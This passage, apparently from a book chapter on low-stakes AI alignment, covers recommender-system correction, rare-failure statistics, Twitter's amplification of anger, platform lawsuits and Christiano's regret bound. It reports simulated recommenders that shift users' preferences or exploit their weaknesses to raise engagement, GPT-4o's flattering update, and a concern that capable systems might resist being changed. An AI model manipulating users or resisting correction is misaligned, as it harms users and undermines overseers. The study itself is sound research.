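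*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Google's engineers added to hold a new video back from viewers who seem unlikely to enjoy it. The filter compares a viewer's predicted satisfaction with the video's average so far and removes the video if the prediction is more than two standard deviations lower. For example, if 100 of the first 1,000 impressions satisfied the viewer, the average is 10% and the standard deviation is about 0.95 percentage points, so the filter removes the video for anyone whose predicted chance of satisfaction is below about 8.1%. To measure the effect on the catalog, the engineers divided both videos and users between versions of the system with and without the filter. The filter reduced exploration impressions by 20%, while the number of videos that the system could recommend grew by 10%. Viewers were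 also more satisfied with the new videos they saw.

Exploration doesn't always help. When Taobao's engineers inserted randomly chosen items from unfamiliar categories, users discovered 0.12% more new categories and video views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant. The engineers did much better with items that the ranking model had scored highly in the past month but that had never been shown for lack of room. These raised the number of discovered categories by 3.47% without significantly changing total views. Even the failed version risked little, because a badly chosen video would probably do no more harm than boring someone.

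### What a clean record leaves open

Averages and experiments can inform an operator only about losses that occur often enough to appear in the data. Suppose that each decision has the same probability *p* of causing a particular failure, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *N* decisions without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

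$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After a million decisions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about three in a million, according to the statistical rule of three.

If a failure costs one cent, this uncertainty is trivial. Even at the highest failure rate consistent with the clean record, the next million decisions would lose three cents on average. At the same rate, failures that cost a billion dollars each would produce an expected loss of $3,000 per decision, or $3 billion over the next million, even though the system's measured performance is identical.

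Three in a million is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. A less pessimistic method is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible failure rate as equally likely before the first trial. After a million trials without a failure, the rule gives about a one in a million chance that the next one fails. At a billion dollars per failure, the expected loss is still $1,000 per decision.

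More testing helps, but very slowly. If a failure costs a billion dollars, keeping the average loss to at most one cent per decision requires a failure rate of at most one in a hundred billion. To show this with 95% confidence, an operator would need about 300 billion decisions without a failure, which would take more than 800 years at a million decisions a day. Each real-world test would also risk causing such a failure.

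Two systems with the same expected loss can therefore look very different to their operators. Suppose one loses $3,000 on every decision, and the other has a three-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion on each decision and otherwise loses nothing. The first operator would notice the problem at once. The second system has a 74% chance of losing nothing over 100,000 decisions, so its operator would probably see an average loss of zero and conclude that it was far better than the first.

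Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the second system but is no longer useful. With a ceiling of a billion dollars per decision, the margin for a million decisions is about $1.4 trillion, even though that is only 0.14% of the largest possible total.

The rule of three also applies only if future decisions resemble the ones already tested. If a shop's software fails only during the December sales, a million test decisions in March would not detect the failure. Correlation between decisions also weakens the evidence, since a million runs under nearly identical conditions may be worth only a few independent tests.

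An operator who needs stronger assurance has to find a reason why the failure cannot happen. YouTube's restriction on video codes, described in the previous section, provides such a reason for a narrow class of failures, because an engineer can inspect the software that enforces it without waiting for 300 billion recommendations. But this only works for failures that somebody has thought to forbid.

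## Fast correction after deployment

When nobody has foreseen a failure, an operator's main protection is to fix it quickly once it appears. The cost in the meantime depends on latency, the time or number of decisions between an error and the moment the corrected system is in use. With latency counted in decisions, the expected loss is

$$\text{loss before correction} = \text{error rate} \times \text{mean harm per error} \times \text{latency}.$$

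Suppose a shopping app makes 100,000 suggestions an hour. A faulty update turns 5% of them from good to bad, and each bad one costs a customer one cent. If engineers fix the fault after three hours, the app has made 300,000 suggestions, and the loss is 0.05 × $0.01 × 300,000 = $150. If the fault lasts thirty days, the loss is $36,000. This calculation assumes that the error rate and the harm per error stay constant until the fix. On a platform where uploaders copy whatever works, both may rise while engineers look for the cause.

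### How a skipped video changes the model

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender system from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. The system's design shows how an error can lead to its own correction.

Suppose a video app overestimates how much campers will like a video about caravan repairs. It predicts that 10% of them will click, but only 2% would. It shows the video to a camper, who skips it. The app logs what the viewer did in one data queue and the features, meaning the facts about the viewer and the video that the model used, in another. Because the two records can arrive at different times, a program called the joiner matches them using a key unique to each request. It then produces a training example that pairs these features with the absence of a click.

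A training machine then compares the prediction with the outcome and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The system copies the changed parameters to the servers that choose videos for users, so the model's estimate for the next camper is slightly lower.

One skip should not change the estimate much, because nine in ten campers would skip the video even if the estimate were right. After 200 showings, however, the video would have about four clicks instead of the predicted 20 or so, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Correcting this error therefore takes a few hundred showings, most of them to people who did not want the video.

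Skips vastly outnumber clicks, so ByteDance's engineers train the model on only a sample of skips and adjust its predictions to compensate. If they kept one skip in ten, a video with a 1% click rate would seem to have a rate of about 9%, and the adjustment would bring the prediction back to 1%. Some feedback also arrives late. A customer may buy something days after first seeing it, so Monolith stores the features on disk until the purchase comes in.

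### Monolith's update schedule

Ordinary recommenders of the time used batch training, which updates the model only after data has accumulated. Monolith could also use online training, which updates the model as new examples arrive.

Monolith's models were usually several terabytes in size, too large to copy in full every few minutes, and the servers had to keep working during updates. The engineers therefore updated two kinds of parameters on different schedules. Sparse parameters, which make up most of the model, are separate lists of numbers for individual users, items and other IDs. Only a small share of them changes in any short period, so Monolith copied the changed ones at intervals of minutes. In the engineers' example, 100,000 IDs change in a minute, and the update is about 400 megabytes. Dense parameters, which all predictions share, change more slowly. Monolith copied them once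 a day, when traffic was lowest.

An error about one video could disappear within minutes, but an error in the dense parameters, which can affect every user at once, could last until the following night. The engineers accepted the delay because they had seen no obvious loss from using slightly old dense parameters.

Liu and colleagues used public advertising data from the company Criteo to test how much the update interval matters. They trained a model on the first five days of data and replayed the next two days in pieces. The model had to predict the clicks in each piece before training on it.

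They measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen ad view that led to a click than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Update interval | Average AUC, online training (%) | Average AUC, batch training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
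| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

On these data, learning a few hours late reduced accuracy very little. When the interval was shortened from five hours to thirty minutes, the model ranked 14 more pairs correctly in every 10,000, and most of that gain came from reducing the interval to one hour. Even the batch-trained model, which learned nothing from the last two days, was only 37 pairs in 10,000 behind the best result.

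In a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, online training beat batch training by a much wider margin than on the Criteo data. Its AUC was between 14.0% and 18.1% higher on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues give only these percentages, not the underlying scores, and do not explain why the gap is so much wider. AUC measures how well the model ranks ads, not how much money the ads made.

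### The feedback ByteDance could afford to lose

Monolith's designers also had to decide how much lost learning to tolerate when a server failed. They saved snapshots of the parameters so that a failed server could restart from the latest one, but it would lose whatever it had learned since then. More frequent snapshots would reduce this loss but use more computing power.

ByteDance's calculation assumes 1,000 servers, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, so one fails every ten days on average. If 15 million people use the service each day and their data are spread evenly, each server holds the parameters for 15,000 of them. With daily snapshots, ByteDance would lose a day's feedback from 15,000 users every ten days. That averages 1,500 users a day, or 0.01% of the total. The dense parameters change so slowly that losing a day of updates on one server in a thousand is negligible.

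The engineers had expected to need snapshots more than once a day, but daily ones caused almost no loss of quality. They wrote that the previous day's model "works embarrassingly well".

The calculation depends on servers failing separately. If all 1,000 failed together, ByteDance would lose up to a day's feedback from all 15 million users. It could still restart with the previous day's model, and the main consequence would be somewhat worse recommendations for a while. The designers could accept lost feedback as a routine engineering tradeoff because it did so little harm to each user.

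### Faster updates can spread mistakes faster

Other companies have since shortened their update times. According to Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025), updates to its recommendation models took about three to six hours to reach users in 2021 and 2022, when Meta distributed a complete new copy of each model. Its engineers then found that many models worked well with a mixture of old and new parameters, so they could send only some of the changes, such as the most important 10%. This cut the delay to between 10 and 30 minutes. Since 2024, Meta has sent individual blocks of parameters as soon as they change, which has reduced the delay to about a minute.

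But a faster system can also deliver a faulty update faster. Meta offers its teams three ways to balance speed against safety. The most cautious is to check a new model for tens of minutes, load it on 10% of the servers, and watch it for another 15 minutes before loading it on the rest. A quicker option is to check the model for a few minutes and watch it for at most a minute. The fastest is to send updates in real time after basic checks and rely on quickly detecting faults and restoring the previous version.

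Meta says that the fastest option assumes failures are rare and that the benefits of real-time updates outweigh the damage over time. If one update in 10,000 were faulty and each faulty update cost $1,000 before rollback, the average damage would be ten cents per update. Fresher recommendations could easily be worth that much. If each faulty update instead cost a billion dollars, the average would be $100,000 per update, and a team would have good reason to wait for the checks.

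A failure at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, shows how a fast update channel can cause trouble. Cloudflare traced the failure to a module that uses machine learning to judge whether visitors are bots. The model relied on a configuration file, which the company refreshed every few minutes to react to new bots, according to Computer Weekly. A database change then filled the file with duplicate entries.

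Converge Digest reports that the file doubled in size, exceeded a limit of 200 features and crashed the software that carried customers' traffic. Restoring an earlier file everywhere resolved the core problems by 14:30 UTC. The outage had begun at 11:20, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday’s widespread outage* (2025). The correction therefore took about three hours, even though the system was designed for updates every few minutes.

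### Testing changes on a few users first

In a staged rollout, a company gives a change to a small share of users and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. In the shopping example, if the faulty update had handled only 1% of traffic, it would have made 3,000 suggestions in three hours instead of 300,000, and the loss would have been $1.50 instead of $150.

Engineers call the first stage a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect dangerous gases. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to give the change to a subset of users, a way to judge whether it is good or bad, and a release process that acts on the result. The third matters because detecting a bad change does not help if the rollout continues anyway.

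Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, published in October 2025, describes shadow testing, in which a new model processes the same live requests as the current one but its answers go only into a log, so users never see them. Uber used shadow testing for more than 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning. A model that passes then answers a small share of users' requests. If its error rate, response time or use of computing power crosses a set limit, the system automatically restores the last good version.

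Uber reports that faults in its systems once lasted for days and that it now finds them within hours. But at peak those systems make more than 15 million predictions a second, so a one-minute fault across all of them would affect more than 900 million predictions.

A controlled experiment, or A/B test, runs the old and new versions of a product over the same period, so that day-to-day changes in user behavior don't distort the comparison. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2013) reports that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had more than 200 running at once. Microsoft now runs tens of thousands a year across its products, with automatic alerts when something unexpected happens. Amazon also runs tens of thousands a year, and *Know When to Fold* reports that only a small proportion meet the criterion for launch. Companies therefore discard many ideas after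 only some of their users have tried them.

*Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025) describes how Meta manages thousands of simultaneous advertising experiments. Each experiment begins as a draft, and tests on stored data can block it before it reaches users. It then runs as a canary before a wider rollout with health checks. Meta's tools for dealing with faults quickly include a "Big Red Button".

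Companies can also make changes gradually. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen et al., 2026) describes how Meta phases out features from the models that rank its ads, which lets the models adapt through their regular training. Abruptly removing the 50 most important sparse features reduced online performance by 0.83% during the changeover, compared with 0.37% when Meta removed them gradually.

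In production, Meta usually removes 1–2% of a feature's coverage a day, so removing it completely takes 50 to 100 days. The system pauses or reverses the removal if performance crosses a safety limit, and it can restore the feature immediately without retraining the model.

Automatic shutdown suits faults that nobody wants, such as crashes, but other results require judgement. *AgentX* (2026) describes a commercial recommender in which an AI agent evaluates live experiments and recommends keeping, extending or discarding each change. If a change harms a protected measure by more than a set amount, the system refers it to people for review. They may still approve it if the benefit is large enough, so this guardrail does not rule out the harm.

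### Faults too small to notice

Large faults are easy to detect, but small ones can do more damage before anyone notices them. Suppose 10% of visitors normally click, and a company compares two equally large groups, one of which uses a faulty version. If the fault lowers the click rate by *δ*, the number of visitors needed in each group for the expected drop to reach two standard errors is about

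$$n \approx \frac{8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{\delta^2} = \frac{0.72}{\delta^2}.$$

If the click rate falls from 10% to 9%, the company needs about 7,200 visitors in each test group to detect the drop, and it loses 72 clicks during the test. If the rate falls only to 9.9%, the company needs about 720,000 visitors in each group and loses 720 clicks, so the smaller fault does ten times as much damage before the company detects it, even though it does a tenth as much per visitor.

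A test may miss a harmful change because it has too little data. Suppose a test estimates no effect on average, but the true effect is uncertain and follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1%. The expected loss, counting gains as zero, is about 0.4%. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) recommends that companies set limits on expected loss and block launches that exceed them. A noisy test increases the calculated loss, so the team has to collect more data before launching.

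Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) says that as Instagram grew to more than 1,000 models, quality problems went unnoticed because rankings worsened only subtly and the company had no consistent definition of a healthy model. Its engineers now monitor two measures in real time. Calibration is the ratio of predicted to actual clicks, which also revealed Taobao's overestimate of clicks on unfamiliar items. Normalised entropy measures how well a model distinguishes people who will act from those who won't. Engineers can receive an alert if either measure leaves its normal range, and Meta says that teams have since found problems they had missed.

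### What correction requires

Correction keeps losses small only if the harm soon shows up in something the operator measures, people can repair the harm, and the operator can change the system.

Instagram's two measures compare predictions with what users do, so they cannot identify clicks that users later regret. More frequent updates would not help, because those clicks would count as successes in the training data. Recommenders have caused harms that did not show up in their operators' metrics.

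A harm that appears late is also hard to correct quickly. Suppose poor recommendations cause people to cancel a subscription after 60 days. If the company waits for the cancellations, delivering an update in a minute instead of an hour reduces the total delay by less than 0.1%. The company could watch for an earlier sign of dissatisfaction, such as shorter visits, but it would then need evidence that shorter visits predict cancellations.

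Rolling back an update restores the software but does not undo the update's effects on users. This hardly matters if they have wasted ten seconds on a dull video, and a shop can refund a bad purchase. But if an app recommends a restaurant that gives someone food poisoning, a quick correction protects only later customers.

The operator also needs a working alternative. Meta points out that engineers can end a faulty Instagram experiment and send its users back to the main model, but if the main model is faulty, they cannot "just turn it off". Undoing a launch used to take hours at each stage. OpenAI had an earlier version available when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o chatbot too flattering. A recommender that can only choose which videos to show cannot stop engineers from replacing its parameters, but alignment researchers worry that a sufficiently capable system might resist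 being changed.

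## When recommender errors were not cheap

Suppose a video app changes its ranking, and 50 million people each watch three minutes more a night than they would want to on reflection. No single video harms anyone, and hardly anybody notices the three lost minutes. But because the error is in the same direction for every user, it adds up to 2.5 million lost hours a night.

If the app earns a tenth of a cent in advertising for each extra minute, the company gains $150,000 a night. If users would have paid one cent to get each minute back, users lose $1.5 million. An A/B test would record the extra viewing as a success, so the engineers would launch the change and have no reason to undo it. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that most platforms earn their money from advertising, so they need their algorithms to keep people on the platform.

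Three minutes is also only an average. Perhaps 45 million people lose nothing and five million lose half an hour of sleep every night.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of error on Twitter, now called X, by comparing what its algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

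In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so nobody could read them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed reflects whom people chose to follow, without the algorithm's ranking.

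Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they judged its author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the tweet expressed hostility towards the other side. Everybody rated both feeds, so differences between people could not explain the results. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

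The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the scores varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
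| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the anger scores followed a normal distribution, the average tweet in the algorithmic feed would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. The effects on readers were smaller.

The last two rows matter most for the claim that recommenders learn what people want. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological feed overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithmic feed increased the time people spent on the platform, so the company's metric improved even though, by users' own account, the algorithm made political tweets worse.

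Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the algorithmic feed. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring users back, and pleasant feelings seemed likely to do that.

The researchers also tried ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less hostile, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Users' stated wishes are therefore a proxy too, and a feed that satisfies them can still harm the people the tweets attack. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with a larger supply might have found civil tweets from the other side.

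The audit gives good evidence that the algorithm amplified anger beyond what users wanted. Its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, though, and because it measured reactions to individual tweets at one point in time, it cannot show whether anyone was still angrier a month later.

### Whether the effects last

A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, published by Guess and colleagues in 2023, suggests that the platforms' ranking algorithms may not affect people's general hostility towards political opponents. Guess and colleagues measured this hostility between two weeks and three months after the experiment began and found no significant effect. Milli and colleagues discuss the experiment as a contrast to their own work.

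Both results can be true, because a hostile tweet may briefly worsen someone's opinion of the other party without changing how they feel about it by the end of the month. Some of the viewing of politically extreme YouTube channels that critics blamed on recommendation "rabbit holes" was also the viewers' own choice. Milli and colleagues note that later research found many viewers arriving through subscriptions and links on other sites.

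However, the Facebook and Instagram experiment could not measure how the ranking algorithm affects what people post, because changing one user's feed doesn't change what others write. If writers have learned that anger gets attention, users with and without the algorithm both read what those writers produce. An ordinary A/B test misses part of the benefit of exploration in much the same way.

The evidence that recommenders cause lasting political harm is therefore weak so far. Nobody has ruled it out, and an effect too small for an experiment to detect could still matter across a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

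### When a recommender changes what people want

Preference shift is a change in what users want that the recommender itself causes. It particularly threatens the loop described earlier, in which users' reactions correct the system's mistakes, because those reactions change along with the users' preferences.

Suppose someone values gardening videos at 3 and angry political videos at 1. The app mostly shows political videos anyway, and after a year the person values gardening at 1 and politics at 4. The political feed scores higher under the person's current preferences than gardening ever did, but under their original preferences it is worth only a third as much as the gardening feed it replaced. The click log reflects only the current preferences, so it makes the app's choice look right.

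Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a mathematical model of this process. One of the authors is Stuart Russell, whose argument from commercial incentives appears in the opening section. In the model, a list of numbers *u<sub>t</sub>* describes a user's preferences at time *t*, and another list *x<sub>t</sub>* describes the item the user chooses. The value of the choice to the user is

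$$\hat{r}_t = u_t^{\top} x_t,$$

which multiplies the matching entries and adds them up, so it is high when the item has the qualities the user likes. Users tend to pick high-value items from whatever the system shows them. Their preferences then drift towards the kind of content they expect to see in future, although they also keep some attachment to their present tastes. A person who expects to see nothing but football gradually comes to like football.

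The researchers compared two kinds of recommender on simulated users. A short-term recommender maximised engagement with the next choice. A long-term one used reinforcement learning, a method for maximising total reward over a series of actions, so it could gain by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. They also trained a version of the long-term recommender whose objective also gave weight to the users' initial preferences and to the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items.

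| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender achieved 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. Adding the other two standards to its objective reduced its engagement by about 30% and made it the best of the three recommenders on both standards. A company that looked only at engagement would choose the recommender that served users' original preferences worst.

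The short-term recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. Stopping a system from planning ahead would therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

Carroll and colleagues simulated these users and designed the simulation to reward manipulation. They acknowledge that real users are more complicated and that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. The experiment shows that engagement figures would not reveal manipulation, but it doesn't show that any company's recommender manipulates its users.

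It is also hard to say which preference shifts are bad. Some are welcome, such as acquiring a taste for opera or giving up gambling, so a recommender that held everyone to their initial preferences would be a poor one. Carroll and colleagues use the random feed as a rough stand-in for how tastes would develop without a recommender's influence, and they propose flagging large departures from it for closer inspection. This avoids defining a good preference, but it sometimes penalises harmless or welcome changes.

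### Learning people's weaknesses

Recommenders can serve people badly even when preferences stay fixed, because viewing time doesn't distinguish videos that people love from videos they cannot stop watching. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) draws on an earlier proof that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from their failures to pursue it. A system needs further assumptions that more viewing data would not supply, for example that what people say the next morning counts for more than what they do at night.

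Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with an imaginary app that picks one video a day from a thousand. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit weaknesses, such as cliff-hangers. Let *d<sub>R</sub>* be the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *d<sub>p</sub>* the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The probability that the user watches to the end is

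$$P(\text{watched}) = e^{-d_R^2 - d_p^2},$$

while the value of watching, compared with doing something else, is

$$10 - 100\,d_R^2.$$

Tricks affect whether people watch a video but add nothing to its value. For example, one video suits the user's tastes but has few effective tricks, with squared distances of 0.05 for taste and 0.80 for tricks. The user finishes it 43% of the time, and it is worth +5. A second video suits the user less well but has the right tricks, with distances of 0.15 and 0.10. The user finishes it 78% of the time, and it is worth −5. A system that maximises completed videos will pick the second video, which is worse for the user.

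Across 150 simulated users, a system that knew both preferences and weaknesses got users to finish about 77% of its videos, at an average value of about −2.4. When a system always chose the video closest to the user's preferences, users finished only 46%, but the average value was about +3. One system that initially knew only the users' preferences served them less and less well as it learned, because it was learning their weaknesses.

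The exact figures mean little because Gorman and Armstrong chose the numbers that determine when a video is worth watching, and their users never delete the app. Real customers can leave, so companies have some reason to care about customers' regret. Gorman and Armstrong believe that serving people's true preferences is in a company's long-term interest, partly because neglecting those preferences invites lawsuits and regulation.

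### What American courts have decided

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury also found that both companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman named Kaley and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. The jurors were not unanimous.

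Kaley had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications for hooking her as a child and worsening her depression. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, she only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. The judge told jurors to disregard the content she had seen, because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

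The verdict is therefore a finding about the platforms' design as a whole. It doesn't separate out the recommender's role or establish how many other children the platforms harmed. The judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), but it is not final, because Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

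Most of the later cases have ended without a finding. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers, and promised changes to Instagram and Facebook, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The deal ended a federal trial early. Meta and the other companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in a separate case about privacy and hate speech.

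A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, ended during jury selection in early November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). About 9,800 cases against the large platforms are still pending, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because trials are expensive and embarrassing, so the settlements are weak evidence about what the platforms did.

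### The European Commission's case against TikTok

European regulators have targeted the recommender more directly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their designs create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The European Commission criticised TikTok's addictive design in February, its protection of minors in July and the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender in November.

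The November findings concern TikTok's main feed, which recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* warns that this can harm users' mental health when the repeated videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two earlier Amnesty International studies that documented how the feed could draw children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal material.

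In February, the Commission had said that TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. According to Computer Weekly, the Commission thought users could too easily dismiss TikTok's existing tools for limiting screen time.

None of these findings is final. TikTok can respond, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (TRT World, *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*). TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

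The Commission also cited figures showing that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. The heaviest users can therefore be far from the average that a company might use to judge a change, though these figures don't prove that the app harms them.

### Which conditions failed, and who paid

On Twitter, the harm from any one tweet was probably tiny, but the algorithm repeatedly favoured angry political tweets, so the harms mostly added up rather than cancelling out. The error also went uncorrected, because the engagement data that should have exposed it made it look like a success.

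If the Los Angeles verdict survives appeal, the small decisions failed in a different way, by adding up in one child's life. A million bad recommendations spread over a million people may waste a few seconds of each person's time, but thousands shown to one child can do serious harm, even if no single video matters. Correction was also slow. The verdict came about fourteen years after Kaley started using YouTube, and damages cannot undo harm done in her childhood.

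The allegations against TikTok also cast some doubt on whether the loss from a single action is limited. A video about despair may be harmless to most viewers and dangerous to a suicidal teenager, so the worst video TikTok could recommend depends on who is watching. The Commission, however, is mainly concerned with repeated exposure and with TikTok's failure to assess and reduce the risk.

In each case the company could tolerate the errors because most of the harm fell on other people. Platforms earned advertising revenue from the extra viewing, while users lost time or sleep and, according to the jury, Kaley's health suffered. Years later, the settlements have made Meta pay for part of that harm. Third parties such as school districts may find it harder to recover anything. *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen’s social media addiction lawsuit* (Hindustan Times) reports that all the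 companies settled one school district's test case. But *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026) reports that a California appeals court refused in November to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four other districts.

The optimist still has a strong reply. Engineers could have corrected the rankings at any time, and no recommender tried to stop them. Better rankings also seem possible without much loss to the platform. In a two-month experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced users' exposure to toxic content while preserving their enjoyment of the platform. Milli and colleagues also cite evidence that asking users about individual posts, and using the answers in ranking, can improve retention.

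The platforms lacked a reason to make the change sooner. Their metrics were rising, and they faced little pressure until critics had persuaded journalists, regulators and juries. That took years, and it was possible only because the harm, though serious for some users, left those institutions intact and the companies subject to them.

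## Low-stakes alignment as a formal guarantee

A bounded loss per action, many small decisions and fast correction all limit the harm from errors. In a 2021 essay on low-stakes alignment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano combined them in a single formula. It gives an upper limit on how far a system that keeps learning should fall short of an aligned one, meaning one that acts as people intend. The argument depends on a training objective that measures what people value, which the platforms in the previous section did not have.

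Christiano divides alignment roughly into finding a good objective and preventing catastrophes. He offers the low-stakes setting as a way to work on the first problem alone, without claiming that the world is low-stakes. He reasons that anyone who gets stuck on the first problem would also have got stuck on the whole problem.

### The quantities in the formula

The system receives a sequence of inputs *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>T</sub>* and produces an output *y<sub>t</sub>* for each. *U<sub>t</sub>*(*y*) is the expected total utility if the system outputs *y* at decision *t* and then behaves in an aligned way at every later decision.

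Because later decisions are assumed to be good, an output's stakes include only the harm that those decisions could not prevent. If a system controls a vault with three locks, opening the first two counts as almost harmless, because an aligned system would lock them again. Opening the third lets thieves in, so that output accounts for the whole loss. Dividing a dangerous plan into harmless-looking steps therefore does not make it low-stakes.

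The symbol *ρ* (rho) denotes an upper limit on how much *U<sub>t</sub>* can differ between any two possible outputs at the same decision, including outputs the present system would never choose.

The last quantity is the latency *k*, counted in decisions. Engineers can train the system on everything up to decision *t* before it makes decision *t* + *k*. If *k* = 1, the system learns from each decision before making the next.

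Regret here means the total utility of an aligned system minus the total utility that the actual system achieves. Christiano's target is

$$\text{regret} = O\left(\rho k\sqrt{T}\right),$$

where the *O* means "at most some constant times". This is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision tends to zero.

### Splitting the total into single decisions

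The proof first replaces one comparison between two long histories with many comparisons between single outputs. Let *y<sub>t</sub>*\* be the output an aligned system would give at decision *t*, given what the actual system has already done. Then *U*<sub>1</sub>(*y*<sub>1</sub>\*) is the utility of aligned behaviour from start to finish, and *U<sub>T</sub>*(*y<sub>T</sub>*) is the utility of what the actual system did.

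For every decision before the last,

$$U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^{*}) = U_t(y_t),$$

because both sides describe the same course of events, in which the actual system makes the first *t* decisions and an aligned one makes the rest. In the sum of the differences *U<sub>t</sub>*(*y<sub>t</sub>*\*) − *U<sub>t</sub>*(*y<sub>t</sub>*), all the intermediate terms therefore cancel:

$$U_1(y_1^{*}) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(U_t(y_t^{*}) - U_t(y_t)\right).$$

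For example, a recommender might make three suggestions that would be worth 30 cents in total if all were aligned. The first is poor, so the total would be only 28 cents even if the next two were aligned. The second is as good as an aligned one, so the total stays at 28. The third is bad and reduces it to 23. The regret is 30 − 23 = 7 cents, which equals the sum of the losses from each suggestion, 2 + 0 + 5.

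### Where the square root comes from

The second step is to bound this sum. Christiano takes the bound from online learning, the study of systems that must act before they see how well the action turns out. The training method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each example in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

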